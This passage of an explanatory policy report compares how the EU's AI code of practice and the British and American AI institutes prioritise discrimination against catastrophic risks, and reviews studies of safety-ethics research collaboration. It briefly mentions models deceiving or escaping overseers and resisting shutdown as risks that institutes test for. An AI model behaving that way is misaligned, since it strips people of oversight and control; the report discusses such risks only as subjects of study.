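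The chairs kept both words in December, but the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still included discrimination among the risks that signatories had to assess. The draft explained more fully that many organisations might use one model for important decisions about people, or build products on it that inherit its unlawful patterns. The chairs merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which cut the list from six risks to five. Signatories would now "commit to considering" other risks, including invasions of privacy and sexual images of children.

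In March 2025 the chairs cut the list to four risks. They moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. The December draft had required developers to define risk tiers, which are levels of danger that trigger stronger safeguards, for every risk they identified, including a tier they considered unacceptable. The March draft made this compulsory only for the four listed risks.

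| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy and other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | Signatories "may" identify further risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | Signatories "commit to considering" them |
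| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Listed "for potential consideration" | Listed "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | An example signatories "will draw upon" when listing possible risks | Examples signatories "will draw upon" |

### Why the chairs made the cut

The chairs argued mainly from the act's definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Even a small, old model that cannot plan a sophisticated cyberattack can easily prefer men's CVs to women's. On this reading, bias is a serious problem but is not specific to the most powerful models.

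CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answered that the same definition refers to models' reach and to negative effects on fundamental rights. The act's introduction also gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of relevant risks. CDT took the duty to report serious incidents, which include breaches of fundamental-rights law, as further evidence that lawmakers wanted the code to cover such risks. It found it "perplexing" that the Commission could reject technical standards for neglecting fundamental rights while accepting a code with the same failing. It also cited research showing that larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so some bias does grow with capability.

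Both sides can point to words in the act. The chairs' reading gives weight to "specific to", but it leaves the act's mention of fundamental rights with very little effect. On CDT's reading, reach is enough, so almost any harm from a popular model would count as systemic and "specific to" would exclude very little.

The chairs also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, objected that only one of those frameworks seriously tried to address human rights and sexual images of children. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias. Companies had written the frameworks mainly to deal with catastrophic risks, so a code based on them would tend to reflect the safety camp's priorities even if its drafters cared equally about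 discrimination.

### Who objected

Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act told Virkkunen in March 2025 that they had never meant to make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary. They warned that developers could adopt extreme political positions and distort European elections (Fortune, 2025). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, suggested that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak wrote, "Fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary" (DutchNews, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025).

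Most of the organisations that signed the civil society letter defend human rights or children, such as ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the 5Rights Foundation. But The Future Society and Pour Demain, two policy groups closer to the safety camp, signed as well. Both have an interest in the code's rules on advanced AI, and they publicly asked for rights harms to receive the same attention. In California, by contrast, no safety group registered support for AB 1018, the discrimination bill.

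The letter's framing probably helped it win support from safety groups. CDT's earlier comments had asked the chairs to rank discrimination above weapons and hacking, which few safety groups could have endorsed. The letter asked them only to put rights harms back on the list, so a safety group could support it without giving up any tests for dangerous capabilities. The letter therefore shows a coalition, and perhaps some goodwill between the camps, but not a shared ranking of harms.

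The CAIDP, a digital policy organisation that took part in three of the working groups, sent the AI Office its own objection to making rights risks "optional". It also complained that the transparency rules would require developers to disclose little more than their contact details.

Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, wanted to shorten the mandatory list further. In its *EU AI Act* (2025), the company accepted that developers could measure and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it thought there was no scientifically established way to test for weapons risks, manipulation or loss of control. It considered loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard. A large company could produce some results on all three risks and call them an assessment, but a small team that shares its work openly would lack the resources to do so. Hugging Face proposed moving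 all three to the optional list until the code's next review.

Like CDT, it wanted developers to concentrate on dangers that researchers had already documented. But moving those three risks would have left cyberattacks as the only risk that the code required every signatory to assess. Other critics wanted a lighter code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that some provisions went beyond the act and would use up companies' limited resources for managing risk.

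### What the final text requires

The final text has four "specified" risks that developers must always assess:

- helping people to carry out attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to cause accidents with such materials;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, which covers large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
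- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also follow a process for finding other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they start by listing risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Under the code, a company about to release a new model cannot argue that biological weapons are irrelevant. It must write scenarios in which someone misuses the model, and test it at least as skilfully as a realistic attacker would. The code treats 20 working days as enough time for testers to assess most risks and use most methods. The company then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It must also define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one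 the model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached.

Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing a margin for error, the company must not release the model until it has reduced that risk.

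The code handles discrimination through a different process, in which the company must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, concentration of power and sexual images of children. It then considers whether each possible risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final code, calls these characteristics "essential". Others, such as whether the harm grows with the number of users or is hard to reverse, count only as contributing characteristics.

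Suppose the new model scores CVs with women's names slightly lower than identical CVs with men's names, and the company's much weaker model from three years earlier did the same. The company can argue that this bias is not specific to advanced capabilities and take discrimination off its list. That argument would be harder to make if the new model marked an applicant down after guessing her ethnic background from subtle features of her writing, which the old model could not do. The process is therefore more likely to catch new forms of discrimination than familiar ones, even if the familiar ones hurt more people.

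If the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, most of the remaining duties are the same as for weapons. It must write scenarios, run tests, bring in outside evaluators and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The main difference is that it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, which it may not do for the four specified risks. This exception is sensible because tiers have to describe what a model can do, and bias is usually a tendency rather than an ability.

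Rights also appear elsewhere in the chapter. The definition of harmful manipulation mentions exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as race or sex. Developers must treat discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. The suggested ways of gathering information include consulting communities and studying the effects on vulnerable groups, but these are only examples, so a company could satisfy the code without using them.

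The critics won a change from the March draft: developers must now draw on rights harms when they compile their lists, whereas before they only potentially had to consider them. But discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, where it had been in the first two drafts. Benifei told the IAPP that Parliament's negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that companies had obtained "important concessions" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). He and Michael McNamara, who together led Parliament's working group on the act, acknowledged the pressure from lobbying and geopolitics but welcomed the result as a balance between industry and civil society (CADE, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*).

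### Whether other laws cover the rest

The chairs also defended the March draft by writing that rights harms were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". There is a good case for this, because bias often depends on how someone uses a model, and a developer cannot test every hiring tool, benefits system and tutoring app that customers might build. The act has separate rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and European standards writers are supposed to turn those rules into technical detail.

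CDT examined each law and found gaps in all of them. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, and many systems are not high-risk. For example, if a general chatbot advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally experienced men, the rules on hiring software would probably not apply. Even when a system is high-risk, only public bodies and some private companies have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it.

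A small firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on someone else's model has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving customers technical information. It could hide applicants' names or switch to another model, but it could not retrain the original model to remove bias. Under the March draft, the model's developer did not even have to tell the firm how it had checked its training data for bias, so the firm would be responsible for a problem it might be unable to detect or fix.

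The other laws the chairs mentioned apply more narrowly. The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess such risks. Data protection law applies more widely than these two, but regulators decide case by case whether it covers a particular model, and it deals mainly with personal data.

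CDT was arguing for a particular change, so it had reason to stress the gaps. An employer that discriminates with AI is still breaking the law, so CDT did not show that existing law leaves victims helpless. But its argument about the CV-ranking firm is strong, because someone has to examine the model itself, and the developer is the only company that can both see how it works and change it.

When the chairs offered this defence, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. The proposal was part of the package that led to the 2026 omnibus amendment, Regulation 2026/1744. Any postponement leaves a period in which developers can set aside familiar kinds of bias because the high-risk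 rules will deal with them, even though those rules do not yet apply. During that period, victims would have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws, which mostly help after the harm has happened.

### What enforcement has to settle

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began.

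The Commission can now influence how effective the process for finding other risks is. Suppose a developer puts discrimination on its initial list and then dismisses it in one paragraph. The code's wording allows the AI Office either to accept that paragraph or to ask for the tests behind it and for evidence that the bias had not grown with the model's abilities.

The chairs leaned towards the narrow reading even after they had finished. In a statement published with the final text, they suggested the Commission announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were mainly worried about how many models the duties would cover. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and expected hundreds of models to pass the act's computing threshold soon. But such an announcement would also help a large developer justify leaving out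 ordinary bias.

Early practical guidance has favoured the safety camp's concerns. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a sample framework for companies that want to address "potential catastrophic risks". Developers can copy the framework, which is based mainly on the code's safety chapter. METR does not present it as a complete guide to the code, and a safety organisation would naturally concentrate on the subjects it knows. An ethics group could publish a similar template for discrimination, with sample scenarios and tests, which would make it harder for developers to claim they did not know how to assess discrimination.

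Outsiders may struggle to find out what developers decide. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, which must follow the act's confidentiality rules. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but these need to cover only catastrophic risk. A European rights group may have to rely on the company or the AI Office to learn whether the company considered discrimination and why it dismissed that risk.

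## What government AI institutes are told to work on

The national AI institutes in Britain and the United States test models and advise officials, but unlike the EU's AI Office, they cannot order a company to recall a model. Their influence therefore depends on which dangers their mandates tell them to study. If a minister tells an institute to work on chemical weapons, it hires chemists, asks developers for early access to their models and pays for tests on toxins. If a harm is outside the mandate, no team studies it, and officials who later want to act on it have no measurements to use. Britain's institute opened in 2023 with a mandate that covered the concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety. Fifteen months later a minister removed discrimination from it, and the Trump administration soon made a similar cut to the US institute's mandate.

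### Britain's first mandate

When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, he promised it would explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, the news site UKAuthority reported. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early testing. Staff would test whether models could help criminals and weapon makers, how easily people could get around models' safeguards, and whether a model could deceive or escape the people overseeing it. The fourth area, "societal impacts", included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy and trust in institutions.

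The government expected to do some of the societal work after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. The institute would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe, or decide whether a company could release a model.

The mandate soon affected hiring. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had taken on 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead the work on societal impacts. Some of its early tests looked for bias. In one, researchers found that a chatbot's career advice to a teenager changed with the parents' wealth.

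Some academics on the ethics side had already objected to the emphasis on technical staff in the taskforce that became the institute. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who lead a research programme on responsible AI called BRAID, pointed out that engineers had once designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, so women died in cars at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, had missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic. In both cases the engineers knew their subject but not enough about the people who would rely on their work.

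Two months later the government listed BRAID among the programmes whose research the institute would build on. Summerfield's appointment also partly addressed the criticism, although he was one research director in an organisation that was mostly hiring technical specialists.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He said the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists, not politicians. They would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and threats to human control of AI. He called the loss of that control potentially catastrophic. He also set up a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems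 such as fraud and sexual images of children.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said his department would deal with those issues through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy) and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

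That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 mandate, which listed systemic discrimination among the first things to test. Kyle may have been describing how most of the staff spent their time, and if so he may have been roughly right, but Sunak's government had promised the public more.

The alternatives he named were small and already existed. The government had launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023, before the institute opened, with up to £400,000 in total for the winners. Neither the letter nor the statement included new money for work on bias. In July 2025, the institute announced a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, almost forty times as much. The comparison is rough because universities and Britain's equality regulator also work on discrimination, but it gives some idea of how much inclusion in the mandate affects funding.

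The institute kept some of its social research. Summerfield and colleagues at the institute and several universities tested how well chatbots could change political opinions, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models given extra training in persuasion moved opinions further and made more inaccurate claims. The institute has also surveyed people about using chatbots for emotional support. Mass persuasion and steering poorer teenagers away from ambitious careers are both social effects of chatbots, but only mass persuasion is easy to present as a threat to national security.

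### The American institute's three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside NIST, the standards agency that had just written the voluntary risk framework. The institute was supposed to find out whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or become deceptive. NIST announced agreements for the institute to study Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and suggest safety improvements. From 2024, a consortium of outside organisations, which grew to more than 280 members, helped the institute develop guidelines and measurements.

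President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but left the institute in place. In February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST's newest employees expected to lose their jobs, which would gut the institute. The institute narrowly escaped the worst of those cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

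In March NIST sent the institute's partners a new agreement. WIRED's report, which also appeared in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, found that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST now asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It had also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. Both camps had called for watermarks on such content, so NIST had removed a measure they both supported as well as the terms each used. WIRED cautioned that the new wording might not change what most of the researchers did.

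On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formally turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Representative Zoe Lofgren had also used the word "demonstrable" when opposing California's SB 1047, but her list of risks included discrimination. Researchers had documented biased software for years before Lutnick's statement, so the quality of the evidence cannot explain why the statement omitted bias.

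Lutnick also gave the centre work that neither camp had asked for. He told it to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. It was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which meant arguing on behalf of companies whose products it would be testing.

| Harm | Britain, 2023 | Britain, 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
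|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Hacking | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not named |
| Fraud and sexual images of children | Not named | Included, with a new team | Not named |
| Backdoors in rival countries' AI | Not named | Not named, but the institute tests models from any country | Included |

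The safety camp did better than the ethics camp in Britain, but in the United States the institute's remit dropped the harm that mattered most to each camp. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), written on the day of Kyle's speech, helps to explain why. "Security" usually implies an attacker, whereas "safety" also covers things that go wrong without one. Officials who think in terms of attackers can easily overlook hiring software that rejects women or a model that resists being shut down, because both can happen without an attack.

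### What the American centre does now

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A benchmark published that month by Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, shows how a mandate becomes a test. Scale had signed a research agreement with the centre in February 2025 and asked which area of national security to start with. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

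Experts then compiled 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked the questions. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got half of the questions right, while the best got about two thirds. The researchers had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even after recognising that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

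Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. A test of how models rank job applicants could follow the same steps with different experts and questions, but officials would have to ask for it.

The consortium's new task groups reflect a similar choice. NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and gave it six groups, one of which revived earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another has "Bias Effects" in its title, but its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. It works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. A third group is building tools to assess AI's risks and impacts, which could include some work on discrimination if members raise it.

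Other agencies have taken over part of the testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the voluntary testing framework in August. The White House did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

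The centre is in poor shape. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A new director lasted only days in April, and the next lasted a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

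### Who looks after discrimination

An institute with a narrow remit does less damage if another body deals with the harms it leaves out. In the United States, two of the main candidates are the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

The EEOC investigates complaints of discrimination at work and can sue private employers. In 2023 it obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, after alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had exposed the rule by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The CFPB, which supervises lenders, told them in 2022 that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving rejected borrowers specific reasons.

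The EEOC and the CFPB changed their priorities in 2025, though their founding statutes stayed the same. In January President Trump dismissed two of the EEOC's Democratic commissioners, which left it without a quorum until October, and the agency removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the doctrine that civil rights groups want Congress to write into an AI law. By September the EEOC was closing complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The CFPB's leaders tried to dismiss most of its staff, but the courts delayed the plan. In November the bureau proposed rules that would stop the main law against credit discrimination from covering disparate impact.

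The EEOC could still bring the iTutorGroup case under the new priorities, because the company's software had an explicit age limit. It would be much less likely to take up a case against an employer whose software had learned to mark down gaps in employment and so rejected many mothers. The mothers could still sue, since Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. But they would have to find out that software had rejected them and pay for the experts and data analysis that a federal investigation would have provided.

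In the United States, discrimination was dropped from the AI institute's work in the same year that the agencies responsible for tackling it scaled back their efforts. In Britain, the equality regulator kept its powers, and victims of discrimination lost only the prospect of evidence from an institute with unusual access to the latest models.

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement among several bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, supervise high-risk systems such as hiring software. Each country also had to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and data protection regulators. These bodies cannot fine anyone under the act, but they can demand the documents that companies must keep on high-risk systems. If the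 documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

This makes public bodies responsible for handling discrimination, but a complaint may have to pass through several of them. A woman who thinks a CV-ranking tool rejected her unfairly might go to her country's equality commission. If the tool's documents do not settle the matter, the commission asks the market surveillance authority to test the tool. If the test suggests that the problem lies in the underlying general-purpose model, the authority may need information that only the model's developer has. It can then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to hand over whatever it considers relevant. The AI Office may have little to hand over if the developer concluded, as the code of practice allows, that ordinary bias was not a systemic risk. The equality commission's right to documents is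 also of little use until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

### The case for a narrow mandate

As ministers argued in 2023, only the state can run certain national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. A university can study whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, but it cannot lawfully collect the secrets needed to check a model's advice on nerve agents. An institute with limited staff might reasonably focus on work that nobody else can do. If CAISSI split its $10 million equally among Britain's four original areas, each would get $2.5 million, which would not pay for many specialists or much computing power.

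Kyle's argument about scientists and politicians is also somewhat persuasive. Chemists can usually agree on whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work. But choosing between conflicting measures of fairness requires a value judgment, which an unelected laboratory has no special authority to make.

But an institute can measure something without deciding how much of it is acceptable. It could publish how often a model accepts men and women and leave the law to courts and Parliament, just as it can report how well a model hacks without deciding who may sell it. The 2023 mandate took this approach, leaving decisions about releasing models to others. Ministers also make a political judgment when they call some risks the "most serious". Vallor and Luger asked which technical experts could say what makes a harm "significant" to someone else.

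Supporters also argue that narrow mandates help an institute survive. After Lutnick's announcement, MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the centre's core mission had continued under a new name because both parties, industry and the public supported it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the centre into law. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist."

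She may well have been right about 2025. Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and an institute with a fairness team would have been an obvious target. But in 2026 the narrower centre still lost two directors and stopped publishing regularly. It survived, but a testing body that keeps its results private is of little use to anyone outside government in either camp. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money. That is possible, but it would also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress.

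### The case against

Critics in both camps objected to the British change, but for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he could not tell whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. His fuller statement, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, cited the International AI Safety Report on discrimination. Kyle had cited the same report in Munich for its warning about loss of control, and each man used the part that suited his argument.

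The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised a different concern, that the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory signalled a British turn towards using advanced AI in defence, where the systems' own weaknesses could endanger national security. So adding bias back to the mandate would not have been enough for AI Now. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

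Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, raised a practical objection in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. He argued that problems do not stay neatly on "the bias side" or "the content side". A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards may be able to use it to get both racist abuse and instructions for a weapon. An institute that records only the second result discards information it has already collected. This argument applies more to flaws in safeguards than to biased decisions, which usually need their own tests. Sestito also doubted that the new names mattered much, because he thought earlier policy had been largely ineffective.

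A broad mandate does not guarantee work on every harm it lists. Britain's first mandate listed discrimination for fifteen months, but the institute seems to have devoted only a small part of its effort to it. Still, critics could ask what the institute had done about discrimination while it was listed, whereas a minister can now answer that it is somebody else's job.

### Staff and ministers

A public institute is a good place to test whether working together changes people's priorities, because staff who study bias and staff who study loss of control share managers, computers and access to models, and have years to influence each other. Britain's institute brought both groups together, and some of the societal research lasted. Summerfield's persuasion experiments deal with manipulation, a harm that interests both camps. This focus may be partly the result of working alongside security researchers,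 or manipulation may simply be the part of his field that still fitted the mandate.

The decisions to narrow the mandates came from above, whatever the institutes' researchers had come to believe about each other's concerns. Kyle announced the British change himself, at a conference on defence and foreign policy, and did not attribute it to any finding by the staff. He told reporters that their work "won't change", which suggests he was not responding to a rethink inside the institute. Biderman said the American changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House".

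One of the researchers who spoke anonymously to WIRED thought some colleagues had made this easier. The researcher, who feared that AI would become both unfair and unsafe, alleged that many people in the field had courted Republicans to stay involved in discussions of AI safety.

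## What studies of researchers and practitioners show

Bills, coalition letters and mandates record what organisations did, but they are weak evidence of whether the people involved came to care about the harms that concern the other camp. The best test would be to ask policy staff from both camps to rank harms before and after working together, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Researchers have, however, measured the distance between the two academic literatures, and a few have questioned people in or near policy jobs.

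### Who writes papers with whom

The largest study of collaboration is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They took 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

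Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by the keywords it matched. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They labelled authors in the same way, by adding up the keywords from all their papers, and then examined the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

One study found that 83.1 per cent of the links between co-authors stayed inside one field. About 47 per cent of links joined two safety authors, 36 per cent joined two ethics authors and 17 per cent crossed between the fields. Shuffling the field labels at random did not produce such a high figure, so chance is a poor explanation for the separation.

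The figure is hard to interpret because 51 per cent of these authors matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit together if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, with no separate category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to one side, and they don't explain which. Either way, 83.1 per cent overstates how sharply the two groups are divided. They also put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on the ethics list, so a paper about regulating catastrophic risk would count as at least partly an ethics paper. This makes the study a poor guide to governance research, the part of the literature closest to policy work.

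Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, accounted for 88.1 per cent of these connections. (The abstract attributes them to 5 per cent of papers, even in the conference version of July 2026, but the results table is about authors.) Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links between authors in the same field to 90.7 per cent. Removing the top 100 cut the share of connections running through the top 1 per cent of authors from 58 per cent to zero.

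They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would be easy to lose. But when they shuffled the labels, the results were almost the same. The top 5 per cent then accounted for 86.4 per cent of connections, and removing 100 authors again cut the top 1 per cent's share to zero. A few prolific authors seem to hold the whole network together, whichever two groups one compares.

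The divide looks milder on another of their measures. About 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors was even lower, at 15 per cent, so some of the distance between the camps may come from ethics research itself being scattered.

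### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what ethics and safety researchers write about each other, which co-authorship cannot show. They examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories, and distinguished four ways a paper can treat the other field.

In radical confrontation, authors try to discredit the other field. In some ethics papers, for example, they argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that real systems often lack. In disengagement, authors stay out of the argument. In compartmentalized coexistence, they include both fields' concerns without discussing how those concerns conflict. In critical bridging, they discuss the disagreement openly and look for a problem that both fields can work on. For example, they might take a safety technique for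 training models on human preferences and ask whose preferences the model should learn.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score the 3,536 papers whose full text was available. One four-point scale measured how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and another measured how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high.

| Mode | Discusses the other field | Combines the fields' ideas | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
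|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they counted almost any paper that didn't discuss the other field. Someone who writes about protecting image-recognition software from tampering has little reason to mention hiring discrimination. Specialisation probably explains far more of these papers than hostility does.

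Among the rarer modes, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist with it or build bridges. But safety authors also mention ethics more often than ethics authors mention safety. Among papers that mentioned the other field, bridging was about equally common, at 5.4 per cent for safety and 4.8 per cent for ethics. Confrontation still differed, at 0.9 per cent for safety and 5.5 per cent for ethics.

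AI ethics and AI safety overlap most clearly on transparency and governance. Researchers in both fields complain that governments coordinate too little. They also want to know how AI systems reach their results and what data developers trained them on, but for different purposes. This resembles an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations that a rejected applicant could act on, and they check training data for abusive or copyrighted material. Safety researchers want to monitor and control a model's internal workings, and they study how training data affects its abilities.

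A smaller result is more directly relevant to policy. Of the 38 bridging papers from safety, 13 addressed public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reports, compared with only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics. Yet seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also addressed it. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that ethics researchers can want public oversight as much as safety researchers do and still attack safety researchers, as the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" did in 2023.

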